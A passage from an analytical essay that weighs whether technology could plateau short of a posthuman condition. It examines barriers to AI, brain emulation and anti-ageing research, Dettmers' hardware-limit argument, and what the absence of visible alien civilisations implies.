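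To prove it, van Rooij and colleagues show that an efficient method for the engineer's task would also solve a problem already known to be hard. In that problem, someone draws examples from an unknown source and must decide whether a short program can predict them perfectly or whether every short program barely beats chance. An efficient method for this problem would yield efficient randomised methods for a huge family of other problems, called NP, and most computer scientists believe such methods cannot exist.

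The proof establishes hardness only for a method that must succeed on every source of examples, including sources constructed to be as difficult as possible. Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, objected in a paper later in 2024 that nothing justifies treating human behaviour as such a source. Behaviour has a great deal of structure, and an engineer's method only has to work on that structure. To repair the proof, he argued, someone would have to define "human-like" precisely and account for every learning system's built-in preferences for some patterns, which may happen to suit the data.

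The objection is convincing because the proof uses no fact about people. The same reasoning would imply that learning to label photographs is intractable, yet computers do it well. Problems that are intractable in the worst case can often be solved in practice. For example, finding the shortest route through a set of points is intractable in general, but in 2006 mathematicians found a route through 85,900 points in a problem from chip manufacturing and proved that no shorter one exists.

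A repaired proof would still apply only to learning from examples of behaviour. Someone who scanned a brain and reproduced its structure in a computer would be copying an existing solution, so they would not need to find one from examples.

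## Why every route would have to be blocked

A barrier to one technology would not cause a plateau if another technology could also be transformative. Bostrom argues that insurmountable complexity barriers would have to block every such technology, such as biotechnology, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence. He thinks this is unlikely but does not say how unlikely.

The "etc." covers a lot. A trillion people living in space habitats would meet his definition of a posthuman condition, and so would a world where good psychiatry had made suffering rare. Neither requires a molecular assembler or a thinking machine.

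A single route is easier to block than all of them, because a route usually consists of several steps and one impossible step blocks it. If a route has three steps, each with an independent 20 per cent chance of being impossible, the route has a 49 per cent chance of being blocked. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022), a philosopher who doubts that AI will improve itself explosively, makes a similar point about bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of an algorithm can run faster but the rest cannot, the whole algorithm can run at most ten times faster. But a bottleneck on one route does not affect the others unless they share it.

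### How much depends on independence

Suppose, for illustration, that each of three routes has a 70 per cent chance of being permanently closed. If the barriers are independent, the chance that all three are closed is 0.7<sup>3</sup>, or about 34 per cent. If a single cause closes either all of them or none, the chance is 70 per cent.

There may also be a mixture of shared and separate barriers. Let *c* be the chance of a common cause that closes every route. If there is no such cause, let each route have an independent chance *q* of being closed. For each route to keep its 70 per cent chance, *c* + (1 − *c*)*q* must equal 0.7. The chance that all *n* routes are closed is then

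*c* + (1 − *c*)*q<sup>n</sup>*

| Chance of a common cause | All three routes closed | All ten routes closed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 34% | 3% |
| 10% | 37% | 12% |
| 30% | 43% | 30% |
| 50% | 53% | 50% |
| 70% | 70% | 70% |

If there are many routes to transformative technology, they are unlikely to all fail for separate reasons, so the chance that difficulty causes a plateau is close to the chance that a common cause blocks every route. Someone who thinks there are ten routes should therefore spend most of their time on what could block them all and little on the prospects of each.

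Even if the barriers are physically independent, learning that one route is closed can be evidence that the others are closed too. Suppose someone is unsure how hard advanced technology is in general, and thinks it equally likely that every route has a 50 per cent chance of being closed or that every route has a 90 per cent chance. Their estimate for any single route is still 70 per cent, but the chance that all three are closed is 43 per cent, compared with 34 per cent if the estimates were independent. If this person learns that two routes are closed, they should raise their estimate for the third from 70 to 81 per cent.

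### What could close every route at once

A lack of energy is unlikely to be the common cause that blocks every route. The physical limits on energy use are far above what a posthuman condition requires, and a treatment for ageing would need hardly any energy.

A shortage of researchers is a more plausible obstacle, since a workforce that never stopped shrinking would eventually halt work on every route. But the number of people working on any one route depends more on what researchers choose to study than on how many researchers there are. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, which is about one researcher in 20,000. If the world's research workforce shrank by 1 per cent a year, it would take nearly a thousand years to fall to 500. Until then, a civilisation that cared enough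 about brain emulation could put more people on it than it has today.

All three routes also involve very complex systems, which people may never learn to control. A failure to understand these systems would slow all three routes but would not necessarily close them, because the routes call for different kinds of control. Someone who copies a brain in enough detail may not need to understand how it thinks. Engineers train AI systems without designing their internal structure by hand, and doctors might replace worn-out tissue without knowing everything that wore it out.

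A general law of diminishing returns would affect more routes. Dettmers (2025), a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, claims in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* that linear progress in all kinds of fields needs exponentially growing resources. One reason Dettmers gives is that resources take up space, so people can bring them together only at a slowing rate. The other is that new ideas in a mature field mostly refine old ones, so each adds little.

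Even if Dettmers is right, the law does not by itself put a ceiling below the posthuman level. The Sun's output is about 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> times the power humanity uses. If resources grow in line with power, that allows about thirteen more improvements of a given size when each needs ten times the resources of the one before, or 44 when each needs twice as much. Whether progress would stop short of a given threshold depends on this multiplier and on the number of improvements needed to reach the threshold, and Dettmers specifies neither.

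Thorstad also expects research to become less productive, and argues that using machines as researchers would not prevent this because the difficulty lies in the problems themselves. American regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. However, Thorstad is disputing the claim that machines will become smarter than people by several orders of magnitude. He accepts that falling productivity may not greatly threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond present knowledge. Some of the posthuman thresholds may be that close, but nobody yet knows which.

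Some routes depend on the same technology. Brain emulations and artificial minds, for example, would both run on the very powerful computers that Bostrom expects a mature civilisation to build. A barrier in computing hardware could therefore block both routes, but it would leave ageing research open.

### Which criteria each route would meet

Bostrom thinks that uploading, the transfer of a human mind to a computer, would almost certainly produce a posthuman condition. An upload would not age, and backup copies would protect it against accidents. It would live in a virtual environment or sense the physical world through a robot, so it could have almost complete control over what it perceived. Copying an upload might take minutes or hours, so the number of uploads could grow as fast as people could build computers.

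| Criterion | Brain emulation | Slower ageing | Capable AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than a trillion people | Yes, if copies count as people | No | Only if machines count as people |
| Life expectancy above 500 years | Yes | Yes, if ageing slows enough | Only if machines count as people |
| Cognition far above the human maximum | Possibly | No | Only if machines count as people |
| Control over sensory input | Yes | No | No |
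| Psychological suffering rare | Possibly | No | No |
| A comparable change | Probably | Possibly | Probably |

The last column is the weakest. A world could have brilliant machines while its eight billion people still died at 80, suffered as much as they do now and were no cleverer. The criteria concern the population, so AI meets the specific ones only if the machines are people. Otherwise, it could qualify only under the vague sixth criterion, which a world where machines did all the work might well satisfy.

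AI could also help by opening other routes. For most technologies this would not affect the argument, because a technology that produces a posthuman condition has already prevented a plateau. It matters for one that cannot do so alone. Suppose that emulation, ageing research and AI each have an independent 70 per cent chance of being closed. If capable AI is enough for a posthuman condition, the chance of a plateau is 34 per cent. If it is not enough and does not help the other two routes, the chance is 49 per cent. If it is not enough but developing it would lower the chance that each of the others is closed to 50 per cent, the chance of a plateau is 42 per cent.

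### Whole brain emulation

To emulate a brain, technicians would slice a preserved one and photograph the slices under powerful microscopes. Software would trace the neurons and their connections through the images and add models of how each type of neuron behaves. A computer would then run the resulting model. Anders Sandberg and Bostrom worked through these steps in a 2008 roadmap, when the only complete wiring diagram of a nervous system was that of a roundworm with 302 neurons.

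Researchers have since mapped the brain of an adult fruit fly. According to the Allen Institute, an international team spent seven years mapping one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex. That volume contains about half a billion synapses, the junctions between neurons. The cost of mapping has also fallen. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* gives an estimate of $16,500 per neuron for the roundworm and roughly $100 for recent work on larval zebrafish. The table applies the zebrafish figure to larger brains.

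| Brain | Neurons | Mapped by 2025 | Cost at $100 per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Whole brain | $14 million |
| Mouse | 70 million | About 1 of 500 cubic millimetres | $7 billion |
| Human | 86 billion | About 1 of 1.2 million cubic millimetres | $8.6 trillion |

The cost for a human brain is about 8 per cent of one year's world output. No government would pay that today, but humanity could afford it over a few decades.

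*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects that the cost per neuron will fall to about $1 by 2030, which would bring a human brain within a budget of $100 billion. That looks optimistic, because the cost would have to halve every nine months. Between 1986 and 2025 it halved about every five years, and at that pace it would not reach $1 until around 2060.

Most of the cost of mapping a mouse brain comes from correcting the software's mistakes. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* reports a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging the brain would cost $200 to $300 million and take 20 electron microscopes about five years. Having people check the software's tracing would then cost $7 to $21 billion. E11 Bio (2024), which is developing a method to reduce this work, says proofreading takes more than 95 per cent of the budget, although its own breakdown gives between 86 and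 95 per cent.

Mapping a human brain would take an enormous amount of labour. Reviewers spent more than 3.5 hours per neuron on a cubic millimetre of human cortex. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* calculates that, at that rate, a whole brain would take about 300 billion hours, or 150 million people working for a year. A human brain is also about 2,400 times the size of a mouse's, so scaling up Wellcome's estimate for a mouse gives 240,000 microscope-years of imaging. But many people and machines can do both jobs in parallel, and software already does much of the tracing.

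Simulation is further ahead than scanning. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated most of the fly's brain from its wiring diagram, using the same simple rule for every neuron, and correctly predicted which neurons make the fly extend its mouthparts when it tastes sugar. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai have run a network of 86 billion simplified neurons, as many as in a human brain. They had no map of the individual connections and had to estimate them from brain scans, so the network is far from a copy of anyone's mind.

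The 2008 roadmap put the computing power for a fairly simple emulation of a human brain at about 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second, which supercomputers reached in 2022. A version that modelled the electrical behaviour of each neuron in detail would need about 10<sup>22</sup>, several thousand times the speed of the fastest scientific machine of 2025.

The main obstacle to brain emulation now is a lack of data. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) notes that nobody has recorded the activity of any animal's whole brain neuron by neuron. A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but it doesn't fully show how strongly they affect one another or how the connections change with experience. Scientists have had the roundworm's diagram since 1986 and still cannot reproduce all of the worm's behaviour.

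Storing the missing information would be easy. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* allows 1,000 bits for the properties of each neuron, or about 10<sup>14</sup> bits for a human brain, which would fit on one large hard disk. Obtaining the information may be hard, because a microscope might not be able to read those properties from dead tissue. If memories depend on molecular details that the scan misses, researchers will need a much finer scan or a way to infer the details from what they can see.

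Brain emulation looks more like a sequence of steps than a complexity barrier. Researchers can work up through the smaller brains of flies, fish and mice, comparing each simulation with a living animal. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* says that faithfully emulating brains with fewer than a million neurons may be possible within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates a few decades for a human brain. That timescale is a guess, because nobody knows how much detail an emulation needs.

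### Slowing or repairing human ageing

The best results in extending the lives of mammals come from mice. In 2025 researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Biology of Ageing reported that the drugs rapamycin and trametinib together lengthened the median life of mice by about 35 per cent in females and 27 per cent in males. The longest-lived laboratory mouse on record, a mutant that could not respond to growth hormone, died in 2003 about a week before its fifth birthday. Ordinary laboratory mice live two or three years.

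Some results sound larger than they are. In 2024 the American company Rejuvenate Bio reported that switching on three of the Yamanaka factors in very old mice more than doubled their remaining life. The mice were already 124 weeks old, and the median gain was about ten weeks, so total lifespan rose by only about 7 per cent.

Treatments that work in mice may do less in longer-lived animals. Two American teams put rhesus monkeys on restricted diets, which reliably lengthen the lives of many strains of mice, in trials that took more than two decades. One team found that the monkeys lived longer, while the other found no clear effect on survival. No one has yet shown that any drug lengthens human life by slowing ageing.

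The next table shows how far these results are from the posthuman threshold. It starts with an adult whose risk of death is 0.1 per cent a year and assumes that this risk now doubles every eight years.

| Slowing of ageing | Risk of death doubles every | Remaining life expectancy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 years | 45 years |
| 1.3-fold | 10.4 years | 55 years |
| 2-fold | 16 years | 76 years |
| 10-fold | 80 years | 219 years |
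| 52-fold | 420 years | 500 years |

If people responded as well as the best-treated mice, they would gain about ten years. Even a tenfold slowing, which is far beyond anything achieved in a mammal, would leave life expectancy below half the threshold.

Periodically repairing the damage from ageing could extend life by centuries, even without slowing ageing itself. If a treatment every ten years returned people's annual risk of death to 0.1 per cent, their life expectancy would be about 630 years. With treatment every twenty years, it would be about 375. Each treatment would have to undo only a decade or two of damage, but the treatments would have to work in every organ, including the brain, and keep working for centuries.

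Other animals give some idea of what lifespans are possible. Bowhead whales can live for more than 200 years, and biologists estimate that some Greenland sharks live for nearly 400. Naked mole-rats are about the size of mice but can live for more than 35 years, and in one large captive population their risk of death did not rise with age. An ocean quahog clam collected off Iceland in 2006 was 507 years old, though no mammal is known to live that long, and a clam's body is very different from ours.

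The remaining obstacles to much longer human lives are mostly ignorance and very slow experiments. Even Nelson and Masel's argument that multicellular bodies must age does not rule out repair from outside. But showing directly that a treatment keeps people alive to 200 would take more than a century. Researchers could get earlier answers from biological signs of ageing, if those signs predict how long people will live.

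### What measurements of AI leave out

In September 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, responded to OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, by announcing that "AGI has arrived". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can match people at nearly all intellectual work. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that on the same day OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns. Huang sells the chips, so his claim is weak evidence. Still, the leading systems had by then improved so quickly that several tests designed to be difficult could no longer distinguish between them.

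A low test score can understate a model's ability, because scores depend partly on the software around the model. SWE-bench, for example, tests whether a system can repair a bug in a real program from a description of it. In late 2024 Dettmers worked with a small model that solved almost none of these problems. It kept getting the names of functions wrong, so he added software that matched its attempts to the real names, and its score rose to 7 per cent. He then made sure that its commands ended correctly, which raised the score to 14 per cent, and further changes of this kind raised it to 24 per cent.

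High scores can also overstate how useful a system is. Dettmers believes that AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, should now write more than 90 per cent of code and text. But he spent over 100 hours building an agent to handle his email, timed himself, and found he was faster without it. He still had to read the messages and check the drafts. Tests usually measure whether a system completes a task, not how long people spend deciding what they want and checking the result.

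Most of them also leave out physical work and research that takes years. These omissions matter because AI may contribute to a posthuman condition mainly by helping with brain scanning or the treatment of ageing, and both require long series of experiments on physical tissue.

### Dettmers on the limits of computing hardware

Dettmers argues that the physics of computing hardware will prevent AGI, which he defines to include physical work. He begins with memory. A chip has to bring data to where it does arithmetic, and the time and energy this takes rise steeply with distance. Larger memories are therefore slower than small ones made with the same technology, because they sit further from the processor. Shrinking transistors has reduced the resources arithmetic needs, so most of a modern chip is now memory, and adding more arithmetic units does little good if data cannot reach them in time.

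He then argues that engineers have used up the ways around this problem. He says that graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI, stopped improving in performance per dollar around 2018, and that later gains came from one-time changes, such as storing numbers with 16 bits, then 8, then 4. He expects that improvements in how chips work together will run out in 2026 or 2027, and he thinks the transformer, the design behind most current language models, is close to the physical optimum.

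The conclusion follows from his law of diminishing returns, which holds that each equal improvement in AI needs exponentially more computation. While chips improved exponentially, the cost rose only gradually. Without better chips, the cost rises exponentially, so in December 2025 he predicted that scaling (improving AI through larger models and more computation) had one or perhaps two years left. He adds that robots will not make up for this, because training data from the physical world is too expensive to collect.

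Dan Fu of Together AI, a company that runs AI models for customers, replied a week later. He argued that leading training runs often use only about 20 per cent of their chips' capacity for arithmetic, and that running a finished model often uses less than 10 per cent (Together AI, *Research POV*, 2025). He added that the models of the time had been trained on old hardware, so they did not yet show what the newest chips could do.

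Chips do have unused capacity, but raising their use from 20 to 100 per cent would give only a single fivefold gain. If each equal improvement takes ten times as much computation as the last, that gain is worth about 0.7 of one improvement. Some of the capacity may also be unusable, because chips are idle partly while they wait for data, as Dettmers himself points out. Fu's reply therefore shows that progress can continue for longer than Dettmers thought, but not that it can continue indefinitely.

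Events since then have gone mostly against Dettmers. He suggested in 2025 that progress might already be reaching a plateau, but it continued. The Next Web reports that, according to Huang, OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's recent chips, with 400,000 more GPUs to follow. This is still consistent with the hardware argument, because Dettmers would expect companies to buy several times as many chips if their costs were rising exponentially, and his deadline for scaling runs to the end of 2027.

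The argument is much weaker as a case for a permanent limit. It concerns digital chips that separate memory from processing, and a different kind of hardware might avoid the problem. Memristors, for example, are electronic components that can store a number and compute with it in the same place. The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling* (2026), a debate between Dettmers and Fu, covered more varied hardware and alternatives to the transformer that were already in use. Nobody knows how much progress these approaches will allow, but a permanent barrier would require all of them to fail.

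The human brain is the best evidence against a permanent barrier. In an earlier online comment, Tim Dettmers wrote that the brain, using about 20 watts, packs computation many orders of magnitude more densely than any classical computer that people will ever design. He took this as a reason for pessimism about silicon, but if he is right about the brain, physics permits hardware far better than today's chips, and the barrier applies to only one way of building computers. Bickerton's argument about explosives had the same weakness.

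A commenter on the forum post *Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen* makes a related argument about learning. A very intelligent person can develop on at most about 3 megawatt-hours, which is what a 20-watt brain uses in seventeen years. A cluster of 100,000 one-kilowatt chips would use that much in under two minutes. The comparison shows how little energy the learning itself can take, but it leaves out the evolution that shaped the brain before birth, so it does not show how much energy engineers would need to train a machine from scratch.

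Hardware that never improved again would make uploading expensive too. The best scientific supercomputers perform about 6 × 10<sup>10</sup> operations per joule, so a simple emulation at 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second would draw about 17 megawatts. Ten billion of them would need more power than the Earth absorbs from the Sun. AI chips, which calculate less precisely, might reduce the total to about a hundred times humanity's present energy use. In space there would be enough power even without that reduction, because a trillion emulations at 17 megawatts each would use less than a ten-millionth of the Sun's output. But the cost of building the computers might keep the number of uploads small for a very long time.

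## What the absence of visible alien civilisations shows

One argument for a plateau is based on the absence of visible alien civilisations. If technology could advance far beyond ours, an older civilisation should have used it on a scale that astronomers would notice. Astronomers have found no sign of this, so perhaps technology always stops advancing before that point. Gelis-Filho's universal limit is one version of this idea.

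The puzzle is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked his colleagues over lunch in 1950 where everybody was. The Galaxy has at least 100 billion stars, and many of their planets are older than the Earth. Crawford (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, puts the average age of its rocky planets at about 7 billion years, which would give a typical civilisation a head start of 2.5 billion years on us, ample time to spread. Bostrom (2008), in *Where Are They?*, considers self-replicating probes, which would mine raw materials at each stop and build copies of themselves. At a tenth of the speed of light, they could reach every planet in the Galaxy within a couple of million years.

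### Corbet's mundane Galaxy

In *A Less Terrifying Universe?*, the astrophysicist Robin Corbet argues for a technological plateau from a principle he calls "radical mundanity", which holds that the least extreme explanation physics allows is probably the right one. His first premise is that every civilisation meets a limit to its technology, particularly to its use of energy. On this view, others may be much more advanced than we are, but they have made no further leap comparable to harnessing electricity, and they rely on no unknown laws of physics. His second premise is that the Galaxy contains a modest number of civilisations near this limit.

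His evidence for a limit consists mostly of recent trends. He cites the slowing of Moore's law and a 2023 study by Michael Park and colleagues, who found that papers and patents are becoming less disruptive. They count a paper as disruptive if later papers cite it without also citing the work it built on. Average disruptiveness has fallen steeply since 1945, but the number of highly disruptive papers and patents has stayed nearly constant, which does not suggest that a halt is approaching. In 2024 Vincent Holst and colleagues argued that much of the fall is an error caused by database entries that list no references, which the measure scores as highly disruptive. Park's team disputes this.

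The supercomputer trend comes from the Top500 list, which ranks machines that their owners choose to enter. AI companies have entered few of their largest clusters, so the list misses much of the recent growth.

Corbet also remarked in December 2025 that AI appeared far from general intelligence. Huang's claim that general intelligence has arrived is disputable, but the progress of 2026 has made "far from" a doubtful description. Corbet adds that even runaway progress in AI would change the virtual world much more than the physical one. He may be right, but uploaded minds living in a virtual world would still be posthuman.

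His claim that nobody can see a use for dark matter is stronger, but uses are hard to foresee. Physicists measured magnetic resonance in atomic nuclei in 1938, about 35 years before anyone made a medical image with it. The last trend he cites, the fall in US energy use per person since 1979, suggests only that energy use can level off while technology keeps improving.

### Why the limit does not explain the silence by itself

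Corbet does not claim that his limit rules out interstellar travel. Project Daedalus, a 1978 design for a fusion rocket, had a theoretical top speed of 12 per cent of the speed of light, and a more recent proposal would use lasers to push tiny probes to 20 per cent. Something else therefore has to stop civilisations from spreading, and he suggests boredom and fear. Every civilisation a probe finds would be at the same technological plateau, so explorers would learn less and less, while the risk that their self-replicating machines would become dangerous would remain.

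To illustrate this, he supposes 100,000 civilisations, each of which gives up after meeting 100 others. With probes spreading at a thousandth of the speed of light, each civilisation would reach that point in less than two million years, after exploring about 0.1 per cent of the Galaxy.

If 100,000 civilisations each explored 0.1 per cent of the Galaxy, they would cover it 100 times over, so probes from about 100 of them should have reached the Solar System. Even if most civilisations learned what they wanted from a neighbour and never explored, 1,000 explorers would be enough to cover the Galaxy once. Corbet's model therefore makes an alien artefact in the Solar System fairly likely, unless the probes left nothing behind. Yet he says that such an artefact would refute his hypothesis, as would a beacon or a Dyson sphere, a structure built around a star to collect its light.

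He acknowledges the weakest part of his argument, which requires either that civilisations are so close together that exploration stops early or that every one of them decides against self-replicating probes. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) shows how few exceptions the second option allows. In its model, one launch starts a wave of machines that spreads from galaxy to galaxy and prevents new observers from evolving wherever it arrives. If the waves travel at a tenth of the speed of light, and the first could start 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, machines fill half the universe today even if a launch has occurred in only one galaxy in a million. With 100,000 civilisations in each galaxy, that is one launch per 100 billion civilisations. The model is deliberately crude and assumes that the waves never fail or stop.

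A technological limit has an advantage over a shared motive as an explanation for the silence because, as Corbet argues, a limit set by what science allows would apply to every civilisation, whatever its biology or culture. But it would explain the silence only if it prevented self-replicating probes, and the limit he describes would not prevent them.

### The Great Filter

The economist Robin Hanson coined the term "Great Filter" for whatever has kept billions of suitable planets from producing a visible civilisation. Bostrom defines it as one or more steps so improbable that, even with billions of chances, no alien civilisation we can see has completed them all.

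The filter may be behind us. Bostrom looks for candidates among evolutionary steps that happened only once and took a very long time after their prerequisites were in place. The origin of life may be one such step, and the evolution of complex cells from simpler ones, which took about 1.8 billion years, may be another. Or the filter may be ahead of us, in which case almost every civilisation at our stage fails to spread. Bostrom concentrates on extinction, but a universal technological plateau would also be a filter ahead of us, and it could stop civilisations from spreading without killing anyone.

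He doubts that temporary setbacks could be the filter, because a civilisation could collapse a thousand times and still have arrived here hundreds of millions of years ago. He also doubts that every civilisation stays at home by choice, because one might change its mind after fifty thousand years, and a single expansionist one could fill the Galaxy.

Bostrom therefore hopes that Mars is lifeless. If life began there independently, it probably begins easily, and the filter is more likely to be ahead of us. Discovering such life would raise the probability of both a plateau and extinction.

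### Whether anyone else is there

The absence of visible alien civilisations needs no special explanation if there are none to detect. Researchers usually estimate the number of civilisations with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, from the rate at which stars form to how long a civilisation remains detectable. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that the paradox comes from giving each factor a single value.

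They illustrate this with nine made-up factors, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.2. If every factor takes its average value of 0.1, one star in a billion has a civilisation. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it has none is about 4 × 10<sup>−44</sup>. But if the factors vary over their whole range, several are sometimes very small at once, and the galaxy is empty 21 per cent of the time.

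Sandberg and colleagues use ranges meant to reflect what scientists know about the real factors, and find a 52 per cent chance that we are alone in the Galaxy and a 38 per cent chance that we are alone in the observable universe. Taking the silence into account raises the first figure to between 53 and 99.6 per cent and the second to between 39 and 85 per cent. The increase depends on the evidence used, because a few failed radio searches are much weaker evidence that we are alone than the absence of any settlement in our part of the Galaxy.

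Most of the result comes from one factor, the chance that life begins on a suitable planet. The estimate for this factor centres on one origin of life per planet, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. About a third of a bell curve that wide lies below one origin per 10<sup>22</sup> planets, and the observable universe has only about 10<sup>22</sup> stars.

Critics object that nothing clearly justifies such a wide range. One critic re-ran the model assuming that life begins on between 1 and 100 per cent of suitable planets, with slightly different values for several other factors. The chance that we are alone fell to 6 per cent for the Galaxy and practically zero for the observable universe. The main evidence for that assumption is that life appeared early in the Earth's history. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because observers may have time to evolve only where life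 starts early.

Corbet reaches his 100,000 civilisations differently, by taking the logarithmic midpoint between one civilisation and about ten billion, on the premise that being unique would make us extraordinary. Kipping and Lewis (2024), in *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?*, explain what is wrong with that premise. Someone who had seen only the Earth might wrongly conclude that planets typically have liquid water on their surfaces. Observers like us could not have evolved without it, so we would find it on our own planet even if it were rare elsewhere. Intelligence is an even clearer case, since every observer comes from a planet where it arose.

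Kipping and Lewis also argue that a modest number of civilisations would be a coincidence. In their model, the share of places with a civilisation is *r*/(1 + *r*), where *r* is the rate at which civilisations appear in an empty place divided by the rate at which existing ones die out. Nearly every place is occupied if *r* is far above 1, and almost none are if it is far below 1. If *r* is equally likely to have any order of magnitude from 10<sup>−50</sup> to 10<sup>10</sup>, the chance of between ten and ten billion civilisations in a galaxy of 100 billion stars is 15 per cent. That makes Corbet's second premise unlikely but not absurd.

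They call a universal technological ceiling "a strong, contrived and unfounded assumption". But they have in mind a crowded galaxy with a ceiling close to humanity's present level, so the criticism applies only partly to Corbet.

### How strongly silence favours a plateau

The absence of visible alien civilisations supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely under that hypothesis than under its rivals. If nobody could ever settle another star, we would be certain to find our part of the Galaxy unsettled. If settlement is possible, we could still easily find it unsettled, because we may well be alone. In the figures from Sandberg and colleagues, allowing for the lack of settlement raises the chance that we are alone in the observable universe from 38 to 85 per cent. Since being alone guarantees that nobody else has settled here, these figures imply that the chance of finding no settlement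 is 0.38/0.85, or about 45 per cent. Finding none is therefore only about 2.2 times as likely if settlement is impossible, so someone who gave that possibility 5 per cent beforehand should raise it to about 10 per cent.

With the critic's assumptions, the ratio is at least 16, which raises a probability of 5 per cent to nearly half. The strength of the evidence therefore depends mainly on how easily life begins. Sandberg and colleagues say their conclusion could change if the uncertainty about the early factors narrowed to less than seven orders of magnitude.

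The absence of visible civilisations also supports other explanations, which limits how much it raises the probability of a plateau. The table uses invented starting probabilities, first for someone who thinks civilisations may well be rare and then for someone who thinks they are probably common.

| Hypothesis | Chance of silence | Rarity plausible: before → after | Rarity unlikely: before → after |
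|---|---|---|---|
| Civilisations are rare | 100% | 45% → 83% | 6% → 38% |
| Common, but technology always stops too soon to spread | 100% | 3% → 6% | 3% → 19% |
| Common, but all die out early | 100% | 3% → 6% | 3% → 19% |
| Common, but all stay at home or hide | 100% | 3% → 6% | 3% → 19% |
| Common, and some spread | 1% | 46% → 1% | 85% → 5% |

Silence raises the probability of the three middle hypotheses by the same factor, because each predicts it equally well. Favouring a plateau over early extinction therefore requires some other basis, such as evidence about technology itself.

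The 1 per cent in the last row allows for civilisations that astronomers have missed. *Imagining the Alien* (2026) suggests that we might not recognise very advanced technology, just as primates would not understand a passenger jet overhead. Searches are also far from complete. Crawford supposes that a new civilisation appears in the Galaxy every year and lasts 1,000 years. About 1,000 would exist now, and the nearest would probably be thousands of light years away, perhaps too far for present radio searches. But some ten billion would have existed over the Galaxy's history, so he recommends searching the Solar System for what they left behind. Even civilisations that wanted to hide could hardly stop microscopic debris from their space industry drifting here. Finding such debris would show that another civilisation had built more in space than we have, which would count against a universal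 halt at our present level.

Earth's not having been settled may be weaker evidence than it seems. Observers like us could not have evolved on a planet that machines had already taken over, so we would find our planet unsettled even if the universe were almost full. Kipping accepts that, under one common rule for reasoning about such selection effects, we can infer little from our existence alone about how full the universe is.

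A rival rule, the self-indication assumption, supports the hypothesis of a universal plateau. It favours hypotheses on which there are more observers, so it implies that civilisations are common and that something keeps them out of sight. Kipping's waves of machines could do this by preventing new observers from evolving. A universal plateau would keep civilisations out of sight without reducing the number of observers, so the rule should favour it more. Philosophers have not settled which rule is right.

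This selection effect does not obviously weaken the evidence from distant galaxies. A survey of 100,000 galaxies found no civilisation using more than 85 per cent of its galaxy's starlight. Sandberg and colleagues include this result in their model. They assume that such engineering has a 50 per cent chance of being possible and that, if it is, one civilisation in a hundred achieves it. On their figures, the survey raises the probability that such engineering is impossible from 50 to about 70 per cent. But a posthuman condition requires far less than the ability to capture a galaxy's light.

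### Posthuman civilisations that nobody could see

If a trillion people lived around a star like the Sun and each used as much energy as rich people do today, their waste heat would be far too faint beside the star to show up in a search for Dyson spheres. Ten billion people with a life expectancy of 600 years and today's energy use would be even harder to detect, because from another star they would look much like us.

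Both societies fit within Corbet's limit, which requires only that civilisations use much less power than a star produces and build nothing on an astronomical scale. He mentions longer life as a possible measure of technological development, but sets it aside because its importance might vary between species. The news site Gizmodo reported his hypothesis as meaning that humanity may be near the upper limit of technological progress, but his first premise allows for civilisations much more advanced than ours.

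Better telescopes might not settle the matter. Corbet says that the Square Kilometre Array, a radio telescope under construction, might detect stray transmissions from a planet like Earth up to 650 light years away. If his 100,000 civilisations are spread evenly, about ten are within that distance. Finding one would support his second premise, but its stray radio signals might not reveal how long its people live.

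A barrier to self-replicating probes, or the enormous resources needed to travel between stars, could explain why no alien civilisations are visible without ruling out progress in ageing research. Seeing none is equally likely whether technology stops just below the posthuman threshold or well above it but short of interstellar settlement, so it is no reason to favour the lower limit.

The two thresholds may be related. A civilisation that had learned to prevent ageing or greatly increased its intelligence would have more time and ability to solve the problems of interstellar travel, and by Bostrom's argument only one such civilisation would have to spread for us to see signs of it. If posthuman civilisations usually become able to spread later, silence is some evidence that they are uncommon. They could be uncommon because technology stops early, or because civilisations rarely arise or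 survive.
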